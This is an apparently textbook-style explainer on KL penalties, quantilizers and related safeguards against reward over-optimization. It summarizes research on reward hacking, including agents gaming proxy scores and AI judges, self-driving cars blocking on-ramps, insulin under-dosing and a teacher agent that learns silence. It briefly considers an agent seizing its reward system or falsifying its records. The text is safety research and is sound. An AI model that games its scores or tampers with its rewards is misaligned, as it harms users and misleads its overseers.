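A quantilizer limits each action separately. Developers of language models have mostly used a KL penalty instead, which depends only on the agent's overall distance from the reference policy, so the agent can choose where to depart from it.

In the simplest case, the reference policy is the user's own choice distribution, $H$. The agent chooses its probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximize

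$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, H),$$

where $U(a)$ is the proxy score of action $a$ and $\lambda$ is the price of one nat of divergence, in points of score. If $\lambda$ is very high, the agent matches the user. If it is close to zero, the agent takes the highest-scoring action that the user ever takes.

### Raising the odds of high scores

The best policy under this objective multiplies each of the user's probabilities by $e^{U(a)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

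$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{H(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a H(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}.$$

To see why, rearrange this formula to get $U(a) = \lambda \ln\big(Z\,\pi^*(a)/H(a)\big)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The agent can't change $\lambda \ln Z$, so it does best by making the remaining divergence zero, which means choosing exactly as $\pi^*$ does. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward responses.

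The table shows this calculation for the four flights with $\lambda = 2$, so each extra point of score multiplies a ticket's weight by about 1.65.

| Ticket | User's probability | Multiplier | Product | Agent's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.65 | 0.82 | 21% |
| B | 30% | 2.72 | 0.82 | 21% |
| C | 19% | 4.48 | 0.85 | 21% |
| D | 1% | 148.41 | 1.48 | 37% |

The agent's expected score is 4.99. If D has a hidden cost of 10, the expected hidden cost is 3.73, which leaves the user with 1.26, less than the 1.67 from plain matching. Yet the agent's KL divergence from the user is only 1.12 nats. The quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ has a larger divergence, $\ln 5$ or 1.61 nats, because it buys some tickets five times as often as the user does and never buys the others. But it buys D on only 5% of trips and leaves the user with 2.85.

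A KL penalty therefore limits an agent's average departure from the user but doesn't cap the probability of any single action. The penalty for always taking an action that the user takes with probability $h$ is $\lambda \ln(1/h)$, which grows slowly as the action gets rarer. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty is 9.2 points for always buying D and 27.6 for always doing something the user does once in a million trips. A large enough error in the score can outweigh either penalty. If D scored 20 instead of 10, the penalized agent would buy it on about 99% of trips, while the quantilizer would still buy it on 5%.

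Raising the price helps, but it also discourages harmless improvements.

| $\lambda$ | Trips on which the agent buys D | KL divergence | Score | Net if D's hidden cost is 10 | Net if D's hidden cost is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.01 | 1.93 | 1.71 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.05 | 2.22 | 1.72 | −2.78 |
| 2 | 37.3% | 1.12 | 4.99 | 1.26 | −32.34 |
| 1 | 96.8% | 4.32 | 9.75 | 0.08 | −87.00 |

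At $\lambda = 5$, the agent buys D as often as the quantilizer does, but it scores 2.22 against the quantilizer's 3.35 because it still buys A on 41% of trips. When D's hidden cost is 10, the user nets at most about 1.72, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The penalty looks better when the score is accurate. If D had no hidden cost, the agent with $\lambda = 2$ would net 4.99 and the quantilizer 3.35.

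### A model in place of the user

Researchers applied KL penalties to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues then used one to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model to predict those picks, and trained GPT-2 to raise the predicted reward minus the KL penalty.

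The penalty kept the model's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. In the tasks about writing style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since people judged only the style. After training with 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

The penalty could not correct mistakes in the human judgments. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize articles, the models mostly copied whole sentences. People rated these summaries highly, perhaps because looking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy.

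Runs with the same $\lambda$ sometimes ended at different distances from the original model. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance and adjusted $\lambda$ during training, raising it when the model was too far from the original and lowering it when the model was too close. The target controls how far the agent departs from the original model overall, but the agent can still concentrate all of that departure in a single rare action.

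The reference policy in all this work is a model, partly because the training program needs to know how likely the reference policy was to produce an answer before it can calculate the penalty on that answer. A language model can calculate this probability, but people can't say how likely they were to write a particular sentence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual method. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the program compares the probabilities given by the reference model and the model being trained, and applies a penalty based on the comparison. It usually adds the reward only at the end of the answer.

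Ziegler and colleagues' reference was GPT-2, which had learned to predict web pages and, for the style tasks, also books. Developers now usually use a model that has also learned to imitate examples of good answers. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that they can also use an earlier version of the model they are training. That version may already have moved away from human behaviour.

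A booking agent trained this way would stay close to what a general-purpose assistant would book, which might be nothing like what its user books. If the assistant recommended self-transfer tickets to everyone, the penalty would do little to stop the agent from buying them for a user who avoids them. A language model also gives almost every answer a nonzero probability, so the penalty rarely rules any answer out completely. Cohen and colleagues analyse further problems that a learned reference has in unfamiliar situations.

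### When a higher score means a worse result

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize against an imperfect score before the true outcome gets worse. Human judgments were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimized language models against those proxies.

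The gold score first rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

$R$ is the improvement in the gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the improvement peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, it falls back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

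Larger proxy reward models and more preference data raised the peak gold score. Larger language models gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

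The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, but it suggests that the penalty helped by limiting how far the model diverged, not by steering it towards better answers.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement. Changes that have no effect on a model's reward can still increase the divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

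Developers who set a budget still need to know how large it should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the improvement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

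where $K$ is the divergence budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

They tested this with a large gold model and three sizes of proxy, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the best gold score grew roughly with the square root of $\ln M$, much more slowly than $M$ or its square root. If we ignore $p$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons justifies only about doubling the budget. This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to let an agent depart far from the human policy once it has more data, and a single user will supply far fewer than 300,000 comparisons.

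### Rare but enormous errors

These results assume that extreme rewards are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the errors in a score can be enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy score as the true value plus an error. The chance of an error above a given size falls at least exponentially with that size if errors are light-tailed, and more slowly if they are heavy-tailed, which makes huge errors more likely. For heavy-tailed scores, they prove that a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

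For example, suppose the chance that a random booking scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so only one booking in a billion scores above 1,000. An agent that made such bookings 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 10 points or more, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it made bookings that score above a million once in 100,000 trips, the average would still rise by at least 10 points, but the divergence would fall to about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

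If the enormous scores are errors, these bookings may be no better for the user than ordinary ones, even though the agent would report excellent results. The formula for the best penalized policy also no longer applies, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\lambda$.

The result is better when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value also has no upper limit, it rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

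They tested two open reward models to see which case applied. One model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked light-tailed. The other's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, but its scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model also looked light-tailed. A search for texts that would fool this second model found none that gained much. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points, with a divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so there may be others that fool the model more.

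Light tails alone don't explain why the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are related to true value, so that the answers the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. Ticket D shows how this can happen. Its self-transfer makes it cheap, which raises its score, but is also its hidden drawback.

An agent that books flights by price probably has light-tailed scores, since no ticket can save more than the full fare. A trading agent rewarded by profit is at greater risk because financial returns are heavy-tailed. A developer could cap the scores, but the agent would then treat large and ruinous losses the same. Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that a harmful policy exists. Whether training would find it depends on the training method.

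### Measuring where an agent ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing both the divergence and the thing that it measures. Their replacement for KL divergence is the chi-squared divergence, which for a single choice is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, H) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{H(a)} - 1.$$

Squaring the agent's probability greatly increases the penalty for often doing something the user rarely does. The penalized flight agent, which buys D 37 times as often as the user, has a chi-squared divergence of 13.4, compared with 4.0 for the quantilizer. The quantilizer is therefore closer to the user under chi-squared, which reverses the order under KL.

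The guarantee starts from the idea that people choose a score because it works for ordinary behaviour. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy score and the true reward over what a base policy normally does, and assume it is positive. For any agent that does only things the base policy sometimes does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

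Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent has improved on the base policy.

In the flight example, $r$ is about 0.51 when D's hidden cost is 10. The KL penalty multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the score, while a chi-squared penalty multiplies them by an amount that rises linearly with the score. One agent with a chi-squared penalty never buys A and buys B on 39% of trips, C on 49% and D on 12%. The theorem guarantees its user a net of at least 1.99, compared with 1.67 from the user's own choices, and the actual net is 2.26. The guarantee can also be very loose. For the quantilizer, it is only 1.17, while the actual net is 2.85.

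A developer would need to know $r$ to use the guarantee, which requires records of true outcomes. A rare disaster can also remove the guarantee. Even though the user buys D on only one trip in a hundred, the correlation becomes negative once D's hidden cost exceeds about 15.5, and the theorem no longer applies.

The other change matters when an agent makes a series of decisions. A KL penalty usually compares the agent's actions with the reference policy's actions in each situation the agent reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, a distribution they call the occupancy measure.

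Suppose a user has a 1% chance each month of joining an airline's fare club, which nobody can leave, and an agent choosing for the user raises this to 2%. The agent's monthly choices differ from the user's by less than 0.004 nats, but the chance of being in the club after five years rises from 45% to 70%. A penalty on the difference in monthly choices would be tiny, while a penalty on the difference in time spent in the club would be much larger. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward, whichever standard divergence it uses.

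They tested the penalties in five settings where the proxy score was misleading. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The table shows true rewards, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best strength for that penalty.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
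|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The difference is clearest in the insulin simulator. An agent could save money by giving slightly less insulin each time. This kept its actions close to the base policy's but gradually moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

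For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent. Only the change to chi-squared could help there, and the gain was small. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, and delegated agents often do both.

The new penalty is harder to apply because a program can't calculate it directly and has to train another network to estimate it. The table may also overstate how well all the penalties work, since finding the best strength requires the true reward. But chi-squared on situations tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which would help a developer who had to guess the strength.

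### Why some developers dropped the penalty

Textbooks from 2026 still present the KL penalty as a standard part of learning from human preferences. It has become less common in training models to reason, where a program can often check whether an answer is correct. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 training recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, omit the penalty. The developers of the Kimi models kept it to stabilize training.

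Developers have reasons to drop the penalty. It slows learning, and a model that learns to reason at length will naturally move far from its starting point. If a program can reliably check the answers, there is also less error in the score to guard against.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), however, reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a penalty strength of only 0.0001 could prevent this. A penalty that weak can hardly keep a model close to human behaviour, so it mainly served to stabilize training.

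*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current model, because the penalty may otherwise come to dominate the objective and stop the model from improving. Each replacement also lets the model move farther from where it began. Ackermann and colleagues show that the best policy after $i$ rounds matches the best policy under a single penalty of strength $\lambda/i$. In the flight example, an agent with $\lambda = 10$ buys D on 2.3% of trips after one round, 37% after five and 97% after ten. The agent stays close to its latest reference policy in every round, but after the first replacement that reference is no longer the user's policy.

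### Correcting the score instead

If the penalty is meant to protect against errors in the score, a developer could try to reduce those errors directly. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* by training the reward model against an opponent that uses best-of-$n$ sampling to find answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns to score those answers lower relative to typical ones, while still predicting people's recorded preferences. Answers that score highly without support from the data should then lose their advantage.

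Xu and colleagues trained small language models to summarize posts and had a larger model compare the results with human summaries.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Summaries preferred to human ones | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to terrible summaries, and the pessimistic one led to summaries about as good as those from ordinary training with a penalty. The pessimistic model had a clearer advantage over ordinary training with a penalty in a test on film reviews, where the resulting text had a 98.3% likelihood of being positive, compared with 91.8%.

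These figures also show that a model can do well even when it is very far from its reference policy. For comparison, an agent that always bought D would be only 4.6 nats from the user. Distance is evidence of over-optimization only when the score is unreliable at that distance.

Ackermann and colleagues change how the language model learns from the reward model, but not the reward model itself. They argue that false high scores often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change to an answer makes a large difference to its score. For instance, an AI judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of odd formatting. Their method, gradient regularization, penalizes how steeply the score changes with the language model's parameters, which pushes training towards broad peaks.

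They compared it with a KL penalty on two kinds of task, following instructions and school mathematics. The table gives the results for their smallest model, which has half a billion parameters.

| Training | Instructions: answers preferred to reference answers | Maths, marked by an AI judge: correct answers | Maths, marked by fixed rules: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
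| No penalty | 12.8% | 20.7% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 24.2% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 41.0% | 56.2% |

The KL penalty helped when a reward model or an AI judge supplied the score and hurt when fixed rules did, which fits developers' decisions to drop it for reasoning tasks. Training without any protection was riskier for a model three times the size. With an AI judge, that model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% with no penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization.

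Tests of both replacements have been limited, with Xu and colleagues using models of about one billion parameters and Ackermann and colleagues using models of up to three billion. Gradient regularization could also favour a score that is wrong over a broad area, although Ackermann and colleagues did not see this.

A booking agent's score might well ignore the risk of missed connections. It would then overrate every self-transfer ticket by a similar amount, so the agent couldn't avoid the error by excluding a few tickets with unusually high scores. A pessimistic reward model would correct the error only if the recorded preferences were consistent with a lower score for self-transfer tickets. A KL penalty for departing from the user's own bookings would discourage these tickets even if nobody had noticed the error, because the user rarely buys them.

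## Whether the penalty holds when the human policy is learned from data

A user who never buys self-transfer tickets has zero probability of choosing ticket D. A KL penalty towards that user's choices would stop an agent from ever buying D, because any chance of buying it would make the divergence infinite. But developers calculate the penalty from a model that predicts people's choices, and a model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al.) argues that a capable agent could exploit this difference, and that collecting more records would do little to remove it.

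### Close to the model, far from the user

Cohen and colleagues begin with coins. Suppose the human is a coin that always lands tails. The model of this coin lands heads 1% of the time, and the agent simply copies the model. With the human first, which is the order that training minimizes, the divergence between human and model is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01 nats. The agent's divergence from the model is zero. But the agent's divergence from the human is

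$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{1} = \infty.$$

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. An agent can therefore be close to the model, and the model close to the human, while the agent is infinitely far from the human.

It is reasonable for a model to leave some probability on choices that don't appear in its records. If a user hasn't bought D in 100 trips, that doesn't prove they never would. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, adds one imaginary trip on which the user bought D and one on which they didn't, which gives D a probability of 1/102, or about 1%.

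Suppose the model's probabilities are those of the four-flight example, but the user would never buy D and the model gives it 1% only because it is uncertain. An agent that only copied the model would buy D on one trip in a hundred, which is a small mistake. Optimization would raise this to 37% of trips for the penalized agent with $\lambda = 2$. The agent's divergence would be only 1.12 nats, because it is calculated from the model's 1% rather than the user's true probability of zero.

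### A rule that fits every record

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal predictor to see whether better prediction would solve the problem. A Bayesian predictor starts with many hypotheses about how a person behaves and gives each a weight. As records arrive, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted them well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. In their version, called Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program $n$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simple hypotheses start with more weight than complicated ones.

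Suppose an event $E$ happens that has never happened in the records, such as the user's first booking from a new airport. For any program that has predicted the user well so far, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and then predicts that the user will do whatever gets the highest proxy score.

The longer program is absurd as a description of a traveller, but it fits every record exactly as well as the sensible one, because $E$ has never happened. No amount of past data can lower its weight relative to the sensible program. It has less weight only because it is longer, by

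$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(\text{target}) + d \text{ bits}.$$

$K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$, and $U$ is the proxy score. The target is a number that sets how high a score the program searches for, and $d$ is the length of a fixed piece of code that searches through plans. The longer program therefore has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the sensible one.

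Every program has a longer partner of this kind, so when $E$ happens, at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight is on programs that predict score-maximizing behaviour. An agent that switches to this behaviour makes it at most $2^{\Delta}$ times as likely as the predictor does, so its divergence from the predictor is at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

$\Delta$ can be small because an instruction to get the highest score is short, even when the resulting behaviour is intricate. Perfect chess would look extremely complicated, but a program that tries every line of play needs little more than the rules. A proxy score that adds up rewards is also short to describe. The rest of $\Delta$ depends mostly on how simple the event is.

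If $\Delta$ were 30 bits, the predictor would give the switch a probability of about one in a billion. An agent that sampled its actions from the predictor would almost never make the switch, so the theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that pure imitation is probably safe. An optimizing agent could make the switch every time with a penalty of at most 20.8 nats, which it would incur only once, however long it acted afterward. It could also wait until $E$ happens, because imitating the predictor in the meantime uses none of its budget.

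Thirty bits is probably too few for a program that can plan in the real world. If the true figure were 5,000, the switch could increase the divergence by up to about 3,500 nats, far more than developers usually allow for a single answer. But over a million decisions, that would be only 0.0035 nats each, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about an agent's total divergence instead of its divergence per token.

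The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it. Whether that policy is harmful depends on what it must do to score highly. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get near-perfect rewards only by seizing control of the system that issues them. For a booking agent, the equivalent might be altering its own records so that every flight appears free.

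Replacing KL divergence with another measure, such as total variation distance, could make things worse. For a single choice, total variation distance is the share of probability that an agent moves from some options to others. A limit of 10% would let an agent move a tenth of all trips to the highest-scoring ticket, even if the user would never buy that ticket and the model predicted this correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under such a limit increases the probability of optimal actions only, even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of the human.

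A quantilizer that relied on the same predictor would be safer if it chose among whole lifetimes of behaviour. With $q = 0.2$, it could make a one-in-a-billion switch at most five times as likely. But if it quantilized each booking separately, the factor of five would compound and exceed a billion after 13 bookings.

### Why more records help so slowly

The number of records affects the limit on the penalty for switching only indirectly, because more records leave fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Once the user has flown from the new airport, the agent needs some other event that hasn't happened yet, and that event will probably take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the second month of your life with the simplest one in the past month.

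They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly, in the long run, than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the number of records and the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses very simple events, such as the log reaching a certain length. However many bookings the log contains, some larger number is very easy to describe. After 900,000 bookings, the millionth is still to come, and after that the billionth.

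Aouad and colleagues recommended raising the divergence budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, but their advice concerns only errors in the score. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues, which covers errors in the reference policy, suggests that a budget growing this fast would eventually become unsafe.

The proof may overstate the problem for an agent with a short life. A simple event a trillion bookings in the future can't help an agent that will make only a few thousand. In practice, the problem depends on how often simple new events occur while the agent is running. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time despite their developers' enormous datasets.

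### The teacher who said nothing

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model described in 2024. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The original Mixtral model played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward.

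Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty on each token but couldn't find a good strength for it. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They therefore capped the agent's total divergence over a 256-token conversation at a fixed budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

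The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns use hardly any tokens, so an agent could collect many of these scores in one conversation. The agents allowed 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A limit of 10 nats was too low for that switch, and the agents under it were silent less consistently.

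The agents used much of their budget on the first few turns, when silence added most to the divergence. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so further silence added little. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, agents with a 10-nat budget left about the same share of turns empty, and those with a 20-nat budget left a larger share empty. A longer conversation lowers the average divergence per token, so a developer who watched only that average would have seen an improvement.

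Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favoured the teacher with less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

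Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents had moved further from people than from the model. An agent that always does something people do once in 22,000 conversations is about 10 nats away from them, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents with 10 nats were more than 10 nats from real people.

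This guess about Mixtral's training data could be wrong, because text collected from the web may well contain blank templates and broken transcripts. In that case, Mixtral's prediction of silence would be accurate, and the experiment would show only the weakness that ticket D already showed, that a KL penalty lets an agent concentrate on something rare. We would need the true human policy to tell the two explanations apart, and nobody has it.

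The experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested. The theorem relies on high-scoring behaviour being simple because it scores highly, but silence is simple anyway and happened to score well under this reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Developers could now repeat the test on much more capable models.

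More recent work has tested the penalty but not the theory. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against an AI judge, with penalty strengths from 0 to 0.1, then had a stronger judge grade the results. The trained models gamed the weaker judge to a similar extent at every strength. This agrees with Gao and colleagues, whose penalty did not measurably improve the gold score.

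A contributor to the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty keeps individual sentences natural but hardly constrains long-term plans. The silent teacher is an example, since each empty turn looked natural after the one before. In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter suggests, without having tested the idea, also checking that a summary of the output looks normal. A summary such as "the teacher never speaks" might be improbable even if every empty turn is probable.

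### Taking the lowest estimate

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is to use a different reference policy, the imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human what to do.

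Suppose three models of the user are plausible.

| Ticket | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| C | 19% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| D | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The imitator books A, B or C on 89% of trips, asks the user on the other 11%, and never books D on its own. An ordinary Bayesian predictor that weighted the models equally would average them and give D a probability of 0.33%, which an optimizing agent could then increase. A penalized agent that used the last column as its reference could still favour C over A, but giving D any probability would make its divergence infinite.

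This removes the loophole in the theorem. Adding an absurd hypothesis to an average can raise the probability of a strange action. Adding one to a minimum can only lower it. If the true human policy is among the plausible models, no action gets a higher probability than the human gives it, and so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{pessimistic model}) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent} \,\|\, \text{human}).$$

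An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic model is then within 10 nats of the human, and it can't do anything the human would never do.

The guarantee depends on which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks models by weight and counts one as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The true policy always remains among the plausible models with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. For 99% confidence, $\alpha$ must be no more than a hundredth of $w$. But a developer who doesn't know the true policy can't look up $w$, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to estimate it.

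They also assume that the true policy is among the hypotheses. They admit this is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think the method would probably still work if the best available model gave dangerous events a low probability, but they don't prove it.

### How often the agent has to ask

A cautious imitator that asked about everything would be perfectly safe and useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then on average

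$$\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The sum of the cubes is finite, so the agent can't keep asking at a steady rate forever, but it may still ask infinitely many questions. For example, an agent that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ would satisfy a limit of this form and ask about 200 questions in its first 10,000 trips.

The limit can be very large. With four tickets, a starting weight of one in a thousand for the true policy and 99% confidence, the right-hand side is about $10^{20}$, so the agent could ask on every trip its user ever takes and stay within the limit. Developers could raise the starting weight by training on existing records first, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think a tighter limit may be possible.

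Their simulation went much better than the limit suggests. In it, a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients, deciding each time whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic setting. Clients want variety, so the employee includes each feature at random, at a rate that suits the client. A client who notices that the rates are wrong quits. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

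Clients wanted a recommendation on only three of every eight steps, so the imitator asked the employee about roughly 4% of the recommendations, which would save the employee a lot of time. But these clients' tastes never changed, and the imitator's models included every possible version of the employee. A real user who moved to another city or had a child would give the agent new reasons to ask.

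An agent that waits for permission will also miss opportunities that expire before anyone can answer, such as a cheap fare that ends while the user is asleep. Cohen and colleagues regard the continuing need for human oversight as a possibly significant drawback.

### Approximations

The pessimistic imitator is computable if its hypotheses include only programs that run quickly, but there would be far too many of them to compare in practice. Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference policy for a language model. They say that training several networks and taking the lowest probability among them may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic. If five networks learned the same error from the same records, the lowest of their estimates would still contain that error.

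*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical method for combining models when some may be unsafe. The program picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts the answer with a probability that depends on how likely the other models were to produce it. With one attempt and the strictest setting, it gives each answer the lowest probability that any model gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. This is the same formula the pessimistic imitator uses, though the paper doesn't present its method as a version of that imitator. For the three models of the user, it would again mean abstaining on 11% of trips.

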